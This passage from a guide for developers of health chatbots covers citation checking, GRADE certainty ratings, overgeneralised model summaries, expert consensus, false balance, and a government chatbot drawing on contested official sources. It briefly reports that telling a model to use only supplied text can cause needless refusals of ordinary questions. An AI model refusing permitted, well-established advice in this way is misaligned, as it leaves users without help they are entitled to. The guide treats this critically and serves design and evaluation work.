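2. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. A sentence that gives one rate for men and another for women becomes two statements.
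3. A program downloads the linked pages.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page. Three statements and two pages make six comparisons, and a statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it up.

The main test, in January 2024, used 1,200 questions. Even with web search, GPT-4 left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For models without web access, only 40% to 70% of the links worked. In a sample of 284 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

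These models are now obsolete, but the method is still useful if a developer keeps its limits in mind. A true statement with the wrong link fails, so "unsupported" doesn't mean "false". A clinic's advertisement counts as support if it makes the same claim as the chatbot. The supporting page can also be linked beside a different sentence in the answer.

Few recent studies measure whether the cited evidence supports a chatbot's answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and found that 116 reported no check of whether the evidence supported the answer. Liu and colleagues measured which studies the chatbots found but not whether the chatbots' conclusions followed from those studies. Kim and colleagues checked the cited passages in a small set of difficult cases and judged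 36.3% irrelevant, even with the improved search and filter. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker than current assistants.

A developer can build a similar check into the chatbot that runs before the user sees the answer. The model can copy the exact passage behind each statement, and an ordinary program can confirm that those words appear in the document. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* used this kind of text matching on genomics papers. Text matching catches invented quotations, but a second model still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the statement.

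*An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* combines a program and a model in this way, and a statement fails if either rejects it. The whole answer fails automatically if at least 30% of its statements lack support. That threshold alone would be too lenient for a health chatbot, where one invented dose among ten sound statements could hurt someone. Correcting or removing each unsupported statement is safer, and *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also favours this approach.

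### When the search finds nothing adequate

Often no document answers the question directly. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, propose coloured badges to show this. A model checks whether the retrieved text is related to the question, whether it answers the question directly, and whether the chatbot's answer is faithful to the text. The badge is green if all three are true, yellow if the only thing missing is a direct answer in the text, and red otherwise.

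The badges were tested on 2,972 questions from physicians and researchers, although Perplexity was tested on only a random subset. Alexandria, a library of studies based on sources such as health records and insurance claims, earned a green badge for 50.1% of questions. System and Perplexity, which both search published research, earned one for 44.6% and 21.3%, respectively.

The ranking deserves some suspicion. A single language model awarded every badge, which Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge could bias the results. They also work for Atropos Health, which owns Alexandria. The company built this library of studies by answering earlier questions from physicians and researchers. The test questions had also been sent to the company, so some of the studies may have been produced to answer them. A green badge doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is, so a single weak study can be enough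 to earn one.

The yellow badge is the most useful part of the design because it distinguishes finding something related from finding the answer. If a search fails, a chatbot can reword the query and try again. If that fails too, it should describe the gap, as in "I found studies in adults but none in children." It should say "I found no study" rather than "there is no study" because its search may have missed one. Even combined, the 720 answers in the test by Liu and colleagues missed about a quarter of the studies in the Cochrane reviews.

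When a search finds no sources, a chatbot should still give well-established advice, such as to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain. The earlier experiment with harmful passages suggests that telling a model to use only the supplied text can cause needless refusals. The developer can let the model answer from general knowledge, provided it marks those statements as uncited and doesn't add a loosely related link.

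### One answer checked line by line

In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. Suppose a chatbot makes the same claim to a 68-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants something for his arthritic knee. Its draft contains three statements, and the search returns a passage for each:

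| Statement | Passage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mg is the safest single dose | A study of how the body absorbs 400 mg | Delete |
| Ibuprofen relieves arthritic knee pain | A systematic review of trials that excluded people on warfarin | Keep, but state the limit |
| Taking it with food prevents stomach bleeding | A leaflet that recommends food to avoid an upset stomach | Soften to "may prevent an upset stomach" |

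The edited draft would now match its sources and still be dangerous, because ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding. Checking the statements in a draft can't reveal a missing one. The system therefore needs a separate search that combines the medicine with what the user has said about himself. Once it finds the warning, the line about food should go as well, since it could suggest that a meal makes the combination safe. With a link to the warfarin leaflet after the second sentence and to the review after the third, the reply might be:

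> You shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless the doctor who manages your warfarin has told you to, because together they can cause serious bleeding. Ibuprofen can ease arthritic knee pain, but the trials didn't include people who take warfarin. You should ask a pharmacist today which painkiller is safe for you. If you've already taken ibuprofen, you need emergency help if you vomit blood or have black stools.

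## Saying how strong the evidence is

Even when a cited page supports a claim, the reader can't tell from the link whether the evidence is one small trial or a review of twenty good ones. An evidence flag gives that information in a phrase, a label or a symbol. To produce one, a developer needs a scale of certainty and a reliable way to place each claim on it.

### The GRADE scale

Cochrane and many guideline panels rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty. High certainty means the true effect very probably lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, it is likely to be close but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, the estimate is very unreliable.

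Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain, and evidence from other kinds of study usually starts at low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five problems that lower a rating:

- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws, such as many participants dropping out.
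- Inconsistency: the results differ more than chance would explain.
- Indirectness: the participants, treatments or outcomes don't match the question.
- Imprecision: there are too few data, so the range of plausible effects is wide.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

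Each certainty rating should apply to one outcome of a treatment, not to the treatment itself. In an example from Schünemann and colleagues, trials tested compression stockings on flights of more than six hours. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots has high certainty, but the evidence that they reduce swelling has low certainty, because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people involved knew who had worn stockings. Labelling compression stockings "high certainty" would therefore be wrong for swelling.

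### What certainty does not measure

The strength of the evidence is separate from the size of the effect. There is strong evidence that stockings give travellers at low risk a small benefit, cutting symptomless clots from 10 to 1 per 1,000. Stockings also reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a 10-point scale, which is a large benefit, but the evidence for it is weak.

A chatbot should also give the size of an effect in absolute numbers. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a treatment that lowers the risk of hip fracture by 16%. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise break a hip in a year, the treatment prevents about 3 fractures, but if 200 would, it prevents 32.

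The strength of a recommendation is also different from the strength of the evidence. Under *Core GRADE 7*, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and a conditional, or weak, one when the balance is less clear. A low-risk traveller could reasonably decide that avoiding a 9 in 1,000 chance of a symptomless clot isn't worth wearing tight socks, so the recommendation to wear them could be weak even though the evidence is strong.

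A model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A model can be rightly confident that the evidence for a remedy is very poor, so a developer can't use its confidence score to show how strong the evidence is. Expert agreement is separate from both confidence and the strength of the evidence.

### Standard phrases for each level

Santesso and colleagues developed standard sentences that combine certainty with the size of the effect. These are some of them, for a treatment X and an outcome Y:

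| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction in Y | X reduces Y slightly | X results in little to no difference in Y |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction in Y | X probably reduces Y slightly | X probably results in little to no difference in Y |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction in Y | X may reduce Y slightly | X may result in little to no difference in Y |
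| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on Y | Same | Same |

Santesso and colleagues used workshops and a survey of 110 people to test ways of stating how certain the evidence is. For low certainty, 52% of respondents rejected "likely", 50% rejected "appears" and 57% rejected "suggests". The researchers had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable, but kept "the evidence suggests" as an option because some comments favoured it. "May" is the safer choice for a chatbot, although some respondents thought people could read it as "may or may not".

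For very low certainty evidence, respondents preferred "the evidence is uncertain" to "we are uncertain". The difference matters more for a chatbot, because "I'm uncertain" sounds like a remark about the model. Cochrane EPOC's *How to report the effects of an intervention* offers "it is uncertain whether" as another wording. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) has a separate sentence for outcomes that no study reported.

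Between 35% and 40% of respondents also rejected "does not reduce" for results near zero, compared with 20% who rejected "little to no difference". A related mistake is to write "no effect" when a trial was too small to detect one.

Survey respondents said what wording they would accept, and 72% of them were specialists in review or guideline methods. The survey therefore doesn't show whether patients understand "probably" as stronger than "may". A developer has to test that with its own readers.

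### How summaries lose the limits of a study

A model can make a finding sound stronger when summarising it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. The study counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

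The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the summaries of them:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse, with Claude the exception, and nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same articles for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

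For example, one trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without changing their body mass index. Llama's description of the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

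Some cases are less serious. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as a generalisation, and by this standard so does the GRADE sentence "X probably reduces Y". Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad statements are justified, but they didn't judge which ones were. The percentages therefore show how often models broadened a conclusion, whether or not the result was misleading.

A chatbot can combine the two approaches by using different grammar for different evidence. It can describe a single study in the past tense and name the participants ("in one trial, adults who took zinc recovered a day sooner"). It can keep the present tense for a body of evidence with a rating, and add the word that matches that rating. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, may also help. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were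 76% lower than at 0.7.

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A developer can repeat the test by having its own model summarise a hundred abstracts and checking whether the summaries include the dose, the participants and the duration.

### Asking the model for a grade

The simplest way to produce a flag is to ask the model how strong the evidence is. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested this on 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included medical and reasoning models.

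The study used 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had some rating that Tayebi Arasteh could convert to a four-level scale. Each model then went through two tests:

1. The model read a claim, and Tayebi Arasteh recorded the numbers in its internal state at the end of the text. A linear estimator, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, learned from about 14,400 graded claims to predict the grade. It then graded 3,093 new ones.
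2. The model read the same new claims and stated a grade in words.

The main measure for the estimator was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the grade "low", this is the chance that the estimator assigns a higher probability of "low" to a random claim with that grade than to a random claim with any other grade. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC for the 22 models was 71.8%.

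The grades the models stated were right only 22.2% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing among four options. Including eight worked examples in the prompt didn't help. These figures exclude models that gave no usable grades, which included six of the 22 models in the test without examples.

Tayebi Arasteh reports that the estimator was 25 to 27 percentage points more accurate than the stated grades, but this comparison overstates the estimator's advantage. About 49% of the test claims had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have beaten the typical estimator, which was right 47% of the time. The estimator could learn from its training data that "low" was common, and the models couldn't. Rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for none, is a fairer measure. Even by this measure, the stated grades were close to worthless, with a median of −0.03 without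 examples and 0.08 with them, compared with 0.34 for the estimator.

It was also a hard test. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh had ranked by an automated score for risk of bias. One sentence about a result isn't enough to tell how well the researchers ran the trial. The study is good evidence against having a model grade a bare claim from memory, but it doesn't show how well a model would grade studies it had read in full.

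The signal inside the models was also shallow, since the estimator had mostly learned the vocabulary of particular sources. A simple classifier that only counted words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 78.9%, better than any of the estimators, and adding the internal states made it worse. When the estimator was trained on two grading systems and tested on claims from a third, its AUROC fell to 52.0%, about the same as guessing. On new medical topics, the median AUROC was 58.0%. The smallest model gave the best results.

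Tayebi Arasteh suggests using such an estimator, or a plain text classifier, to flag weakly supported claims for review. Its AUROC for this task was 69.2%, but its median accuracy was 70.6%, lower than the 72.9% that flagging every claim would have achieved. At best, it could help a reviewer decide which claims to check first. The study didn't include the large commercial models behind most health chatbots, which might do better.

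### Fixed rules that were too cautious

A developer could instead write explicit rules for turning evidence into a grade. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tried this in *CalBrief* with 16 sets of AI research papers and 96 conclusions drawn from them. People had labelled 61 conclusions as moderately supported and 35 as weakly supported. The system uses a model to identify what each paper contributes and what evidence is missing, then applies fixed rules to assign one of four labels: moderate, weak, uncertain or insufficient evidence.

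The rules downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions. Only 3% of all the labels were right, compared with 64% if every conclusion had been labelled moderate.

To find out why scores fell, Fu and colleagues had three commercial models label the same conclusions directly. About 63% of the loss came from offering four labels instead of two, and most of the rest came from the rules. Some of that 63% is due to the scoring, because the human labels had only two options, so every "uncertain" counted as a mistake. When Fu and colleagues merged the two extra labels into "weak", Claude Sonnet's best result was better than when it had only two labels, but GPT-4o and Gemini Flash didn't improve.

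The rules treated a conclusion with limited scope as one with weak support, a mistake that a health chatbot could easily make. Suppose good trials show that a drug relieves migraine in adults. The claim "this drug relieves migraine in adults" deserves a high rating even if nobody has studied children. If a parent asks about a child, the answer is a separate claim, and a reviewer would lower its rating for indirectness.

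### A separate assessor

A third design uses a separate system to judge the studies in advance. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes one that has processed 4,347 papers, most of them reports of randomised trials. Kurate collects each paper with its registration and protocol, where available, and uses language models to extract the facts. The models must link each fact to a passage or mark it as unavailable. Kurate then scores the paper on eight points, such as statistical power and selective reporting, and gives it a grade from A to F.

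The links make the judgements easy to check. For SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure targets, Kurate shows the outcome the researchers registered in advance beside the one they published, so a reader can see that they match.

Vowels and Cummins compared the extracted facts with experts' labels for 60 documents. The facts matched the labels in 221 of 242 cases for protocols and 294 of 370 for published results. Confidence intervals, the ranges that reviewers use to judge imprecision, matched in only 19 of 30 cases.

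Nobody has yet checked Kurate's grades against expert judgement. A grade can also mislead if used alone, since Kurate rejected 72 of its 280 A-grade papers as evidence after a separate check for serious problems. Kurate grades papers one at a time, whereas a GRADE rating depends partly on whether the studies agree and whether some are missing, which can't be judged from a single paper.

Other work supports keeping people involved. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concludes that models can't reliably check by themselves whether a trial report follows CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an estimate that human appraisal takes 30 to 60 minutes per study. That is too slow while a user waits, but people can check stored grades for common questions.

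### Choosing between the designs

| Source of the flag | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model grades its own claim | Only for internal checks | The grade may carry almost no information |
| A program copies the rating from a review or guideline | A recent review covers the same people, treatment and outcome | The rating is out of date or answers a different question |
| A separate assessor grades the studies | No suitable review exists, and people can check the result | Nobody has validated the grades |

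Copying reviewers' ratings has the best support, because trained reviewers have read the studies and judged them together. The program should copy the rating and the effect but not the reviewers' sentences, which can overstate the evidence. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found 139 cases where reviewers stressed a difference that was not statistically significant. In 26.6% of these cases, they stated the difference as a fact without mentioning the uncertainty.

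Letter grades in guidelines need extra care because they often rate the recommendation rather than the evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives a D when it recommends against a service because it has at least moderate certainty that the service doesn't help or does more harm than good. Tayebi Arasteh confused the two by converting D to very low certainty, but this affected too few claims to change the results.

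Once the program has the rating and the effect size, it can look up the phrase in a table. GRADEpro, the software that reviewers use for GRADE, already generates sentences this way. Santesso and colleagues warn that automatic wording gets monotonous, so the chatbot can vary the sentence but should keep "probably" and "may". A final check should confirm that these words remain, since a model that rewrites the draft may drop them.

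If no rating exists, the chatbot can describe the evidence without assigning it a level. Readers can learn a good deal about the strength of the evidence from a sentence such as "One trial in 60 adults found fewer colds over three months."

### One supplement claim from evidence to flag

Suppose a parent writes that her three-year-old son is starting antibiotics and asks whether probiotics will stop him getting diarrhoea. The model's draft reads: "Probiotics prevent diarrhoea from antibiotics and are safe." Schünemann and colleagues give the results of a review on this question as an example. A live product would need the latest version of the review, but the figures show how the steps work:

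| | Children under 5 | Children over 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,474 in 7 trials | 624 in 4 trials |
| Diarrhoea without probiotics | 22.3% | 11.2% |
| Diarrhoea with probiotics | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| Plausible difference, in percentage points | 10.1 to 15.8 fewer | 5.3 fewer to 2.4 more |
| Certainty | Moderate | Low |
| Reason for the rating | Many children dropped out | Many dropped out, and the range is wide |

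Each of the draft's two claims needs a flag. For diarrhoea, the first column applies because of the boy's age. The certainty is moderate, so the right word is "probably". A fall of 13 in 100 counts as large if the developer's medical advisers have set the threshold at, say, 10 in 100.

The word "safe" is a claim about side effects, a separate outcome with its own certainty rating. Side effects occurred in 2.3% of children who took probiotics and 1.8% of those who didn't. The certainty of this evidence is low, partly because only 11 of the 16 trials reported side effects. "Safe" therefore has to be changed to "may make little or no difference to side effects".

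The system then adds the scope. The children in these trials were taking antibiotics, the dose was 5 billion live microbes a day, and the researchers followed them for between ten days and three months. A separate search for safety warnings adds the last sentence of the reply:

> Probiotics probably prevent a lot of the diarrhoea that antibiotics cause in children under five. In trials, about 9 in 100 children who took them with antibiotics got diarrhoea, compared with 22 in 100 who didn't. The dose was 5 billion live microbes a day, and the trials followed the children for up to three months. Probiotics may make little or no difference to side effects, but some trials didn't report these. If your son has a weak immune system or is seriously ill, it's best to ask your doctor first.

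If the boy were seven, the first sentence would say that probiotics "may" prevent some diarrhoea, and the numbers would be 9 in 100 and 11 in 100. If his mother then asks whether she should take probiotics daily to avoid colds, none of these ratings applies, and the system has to search again.

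## Saying whether experts agree

A parent who reads that probiotics "probably" prevent diarrhoea may also want to know whether doctors agree about giving them. An evidence rating doesn't show this, because experts sometimes agree when the evidence is weak and disagree when there is plenty of it. A scientific consensus is the position that the great majority of relevant experts hold based on the whole body of evidence.

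### Why agreement needs its own label

Adrenaline is the first treatment for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can stop a person breathing. Allergy specialists around the world agree on this, although a Cochrane review found no randomised trials of adrenaline for anaphylaxis. Such a trial would mean giving a placebo to people who might die within minutes. Doctors rely instead on what adrenaline does to the airways and blood pressure, and on records of people who died when they got it late or not at all. Under GRADE, this evidence would typically rate as low or very low. If a chatbot showed only that rating, someone might hesitate to use their injector.

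Experts can disagree even when there is a lot of evidence, as they do about breast screening for women in their forties. One British trial randomly assigned about 160,000 women to yearly mammograms from around the age of 40 or to usual care, and screening prevented roughly one breast cancer death per 1,000 women screened. Yet in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40, while its Canadian counterpart suggested in a draft that women in their forties not be screened routinely. The panels differ largely over whether a small benefit outweighs false alarms and the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Another large trial might not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about values.

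A chatbot therefore needs to store how much experts agree separately from how certain the evidence is, and mention both when one is high and the other is low. For adrenaline, it could write: "Allergy specialists agree that you should use it at once, although no trial has compared it with a placebo." It should tell a 43-year-old who asks about mammograms what the panels disagree about, because her own view of the trade-off matters.

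### How to establish a consensus

A developer can look for agreement in several places:

- Systematic reviews show what the evidence supports, but not how many experts accept it. If independent teams keep reaching the same conclusion, agreement is likely.
- Guidelines from several countries show what expert panels recommend. They may differ because of costs or because a disease is more common in one country.
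- Statements by professional bodies often address the exact question, but a small committee may have written them.
- Surveys of experts measure agreement directly. They are rare, and the result depends on who counts as an expert and who replies.

None of these is safe to use alone. Freethink's opinion piece *How consensus can undermine science* argues that professional bodies have used consensus statements to shut down debate, and that their statements on violent media distorted research on the subject. This is one writer's view, but it is a good reason to check a professional body's statement against a systematic review.

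Comparing countries can also mislead. President Trump has asked the United States to align itself with countries that give fewer vaccines, and the vaccine researcher Paul Offit replies in The Philadelphia Citizen that perhaps Denmark should look to the United States instead. Whoever is right, Denmark's shorter schedule doesn't show that Danish experts consider the other vaccines dangerous. A system should compare what authorities conclude about the same factual claim, such as whether a vaccine causes a certain illness, separately from their schedules. It should also check whether those conclusions are independent. If six countries adopt the World Health Organization's advice without reviewing the evidence themselves, there has been only one assessment.

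As with evidence grades, a developer can store records for common questions after people have checked them. Each record would hold the exact claim, each expert body's position, the date and the reasons given. A program can then select one of four labels: "experts broadly agree", "experts agree on the facts but not on what to do", "experts disagree" or "I found no clear position". When the search finds little, "I found no clear position" is the right default.

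### Why counting papers fails

Counting how many papers support a claim can give a misleading picture of whether experts agree. Consensus, a search tool for academics that uses AI to summarise papers, has a coloured bar, the Consensus Meter, showing how many of the papers it found answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, the science writer Jonathan Jarry describes testing the tool in 2025. For the question "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", the bar leaned clearly towards "yes", although the text beside it said that the evidence in humans was insufficient. The bar also leaned towards "yes" on whether craniosacral therapy, a kind of light touch on the head and back, relieves chronic pain.

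Jarry thinks this happens because the bar uses a limited number of papers and doesn't seem to account for their quality, so a study in mice can count as much as a large trial in people. The literature is also lopsided, because much of the criticism of pseudoscience appears in blogs, magazines and podcasts that the tool doesn't search.

Counting positive trials can badly misrepresent the evidence. Suppose that 12 trials with 40 people each find that a supplement improves sleep by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). This would mean that the average person taking it sleeps better than about 66% of those who don't. A thirteenth trial, with 4,000 people, finds no effect. Yet 12 of the 13 trials, or 92%, are positive.

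Weighting each trial by its size gives

(12 × 40 × 0.4 + 4,000 × 0) / 4,480 ≈ 0.04.

If half the people in every trial took the supplement, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is about 2/√N for N people. For all 4,480 people it is 0.03, so the 95% interval is about −0.02 to 0.10. The effect is probably tiny and may be zero. None of the small trials is convincing alone either, because each has an interval of about −0.22 to 1.02.

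But weighting by size doesn't settle the matter. A random-effects average, another standard method, assumes that the true effect varies between trials, and it gives small trials more weight:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Counting trials | 92% positive |
| Weighting by size | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Random-effects average | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

A reviewer would ask why the small trials differ so much from the large one. Researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. But if the supplement does nothing, about one small trial in ten would still find an effect of 0.4 or more by chance, so researchers would have to run well over 100 trials to get 12 like these. Unpublished results are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the reviewer would also look for flaws in the trials, such as participants knowing what they were taking. A developer can automate the arithmetic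 but not the judgement about why the trials differ.

Jarry also found that Consensus gave inconsistent answers. A question about the "benefits" of cupping, which uses suction on the skin, produced a favourable summary, while a question about the "scientific consensus" on it produced a sober one based on different papers. Jarry then asked three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is in pregnancy. Only one answer explained that the mother's illness, rather than the drug, might account for the developmental problems some studies had found in children. The tool may have improved since these tests, but the remedy for any version is a stored record, which gives everyone the same verdict however they phrase the question.

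### What happens when people hear about a consensus

Telling people that experts agree changes what they think experts believe much more than it changes what they believe themselves. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. After a single message, people's estimates of expert agreement rose by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the scientific facts rose by only 0.12. The smaller rise means that the average person who got the message believed the facts more firmly than about 55% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

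Most of this research concerns climate change, but one large health experiment measured whether people got vaccinated. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed almost 10,000 Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the vaccines. Most of the public thought that only half did. The researchers told some of about 2,100 people the true figure, and vaccination among those told was about 4 percentage points higher over the following nine months. The message suited this audience unusually well because people had badly underestimated the agreement and could act on the correction straight away. It would probably do less where people already know what doctors think.

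Some worry that such messages provoke the people they are meant to persuade. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 people. It reports that the messages may irritate conservatives, but found no evidence overall that they backfire. The size of the benefit is less certain. Landrum and Slater describe objections to the statistics behind the theory that seeing agreement leads people to accept a claim and then to support policies based on it. They also note that some later studies failed to reproduce the original findings.

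Explaining why expert agreement matters may help correct false beliefs. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, ran three experiments with more than 1,500 US adults who held false beliefs. Participants first learned why a consensus is informative and how to recognise one, then read a news article that reported one. This corrected more false beliefs about genetically modified food than the article alone, but it may not have worked for climate change. A chatbot can do something similar in half a sentence, such as "teams in several countries checked this separately and got the same result".

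### False balance

False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as if they had equal standing. When Jarry asked eight AI tools about the benefits of homeopathy for colds and similar infections, most did well. But ChatGPT presented the homeopaths' view beside the scientific one and left the user to choose. Microsoft's Copilot did worse, listing many "reported benefits".

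Stating how many experts take each side doesn't fully correct the false impression created by giving both sides equal space. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler showed all participants how many experts took each side on various economic questions. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided. A chatbot that writes "95% of specialists disagree" and then gives each side a paragraph of equal length may still leave the impression that specialists are evenly divided.

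Retrieved pages can introduce false balance into a chatbot's answers. Improve the News, a site that sets out competing accounts of news stories, followed a passage calling the question of vaccines and autism "settled science" with another claiming that over 100 studies show links between vaccines and developmental disorders. A model that summarises the page accurately will reproduce that balance. The developer can prevent this by taking the verdict from the stored record and using retrieved pages only for details. The answer should start with the well-supported view. It should mention the other view only if the user is likely to encounter it, and should then explain why experts reject it.

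A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and invent a consensus. If it told the 43-year-old that "experts recommend" mammograms from 40, it would hide a real disagreement. A rule against presenting two sides would cause this error, so whether an answer presents one side or two has to depend on whether experts disagree.

### When an official body leaves the consensus

Developers often treat a national health agency as the final authority. This became harder in November 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. According to the Associated Press' *Scientists push back as Trump and RFK Jr. promote false links* (2025), the new text contradicted the scientific conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism. The Partnership to Fight Infectious Disease's *Medical, Public Health, and Congressional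 Leaders Condemn CDC Website Changes* (2025) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said he had ordered the change.

The studies had not changed. In a formal request for correction, Larson objected to the page's claim that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link between vaccination and autism. The request listed several studies that had looked for a link between vaccination and autism or related disorders and found none. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation told ABC17 News that administrators had supplied the page's text and that no CDC scientist had vetted it.

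IFLScience's *Under RFK Jr., CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus On Autism And Vaccines* reported that the CDC page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", apparently because Kennedy had promised a senator not to alter the site's language on the subject. A chatbot that splits the page into passages could retrieve the heading for one user and the text that contradicts it for another, and cite the CDC both times.

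### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering "only from official government sources". For health, these include the CDC and other agencies that Kennedy runs. The physician Céline Gounder tested it for CBS News with 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) that it got some right and others wrong. Defend Public Health's *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026) cites Offit's harsher view that America.gov gives false and biased information about vaccines. Defend Public Health campaigns against Kennedy's policies, and Offit is one of Kennedy's best-known critics, so their general verdict is weaker evidence than the chatbot's specific answers.

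One such answer contradicted President Trump's claim that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) found that America.gov denied any such requirement. It cited CDC material on protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, and explained that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. Restricting a chatbot to official sources therefore doesn't make it repeat whatever officials claim, but its answers do depend on which official documents are online and who last edited them.

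Legum found that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices on the morning of the launch, refused it in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that some users got answers to political questions while others got refusals. These examples aren't about health, but a government that can block an awkward answer about prices could also block one about vaccines.

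### Three ways to handle the conflict

A developer could defer to the national authority, which knows local conditions and answers to elected politicians. A private company would then avoid choosing between experts. Insurers and federal programmes also rely on the national vaccine committee's recommendations, according to California Healthline, although states don't have to follow them. But the chatbot would repeat the authority's mistakes to everyone, and deferring may not win much trust. In a KFF poll, only 38% of the US public had confidence that federal health agencies base their decisions on science, and 34% that they act independently.

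Citing several authorities makes an answer less vulnerable to a change at any one of them. But someone has to choose which ones to cite, and critics can fairly ask who that is. If the authorities disagree, a bare list also leaves readers to resolve the contradiction, which they may not be equipped to do.

Third, the chatbot can name the disagreement and explain it, which prepares people who will see the official page anyway. This carries some risk of false balance. Experiments also suggest that hearing about disagreement among scientists makes people's attitudes slightly less favourable, though it doesn't seem to make the source less credible. The risk is smaller if the chatbot gives its conclusion first and explains why one body differs.

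When a user asks a question of fact, a chatbot should state the wider scientific position and name any official body that departs from it. When the user asks about a rule, such as which vaccines a school requires, the chatbot should first give the position of the authority that sets the rule, even if outside experts think the rule is wrong.

The developer should decide in advance what counts as an official body departing from expert consensus, and apply the same test whichever party is in power. A reasonable test is whether current systematic reviews and several independent authorities contradict the official position, and whether the body has published new evidence for it. New evidence matters because an agency that disagrees with the others is sometimes right before they are. If a regulator withdraws a drug after seeing new reports of liver damage, other countries' approvals may be out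 of date, and a chatbot should pass on the warning at once.

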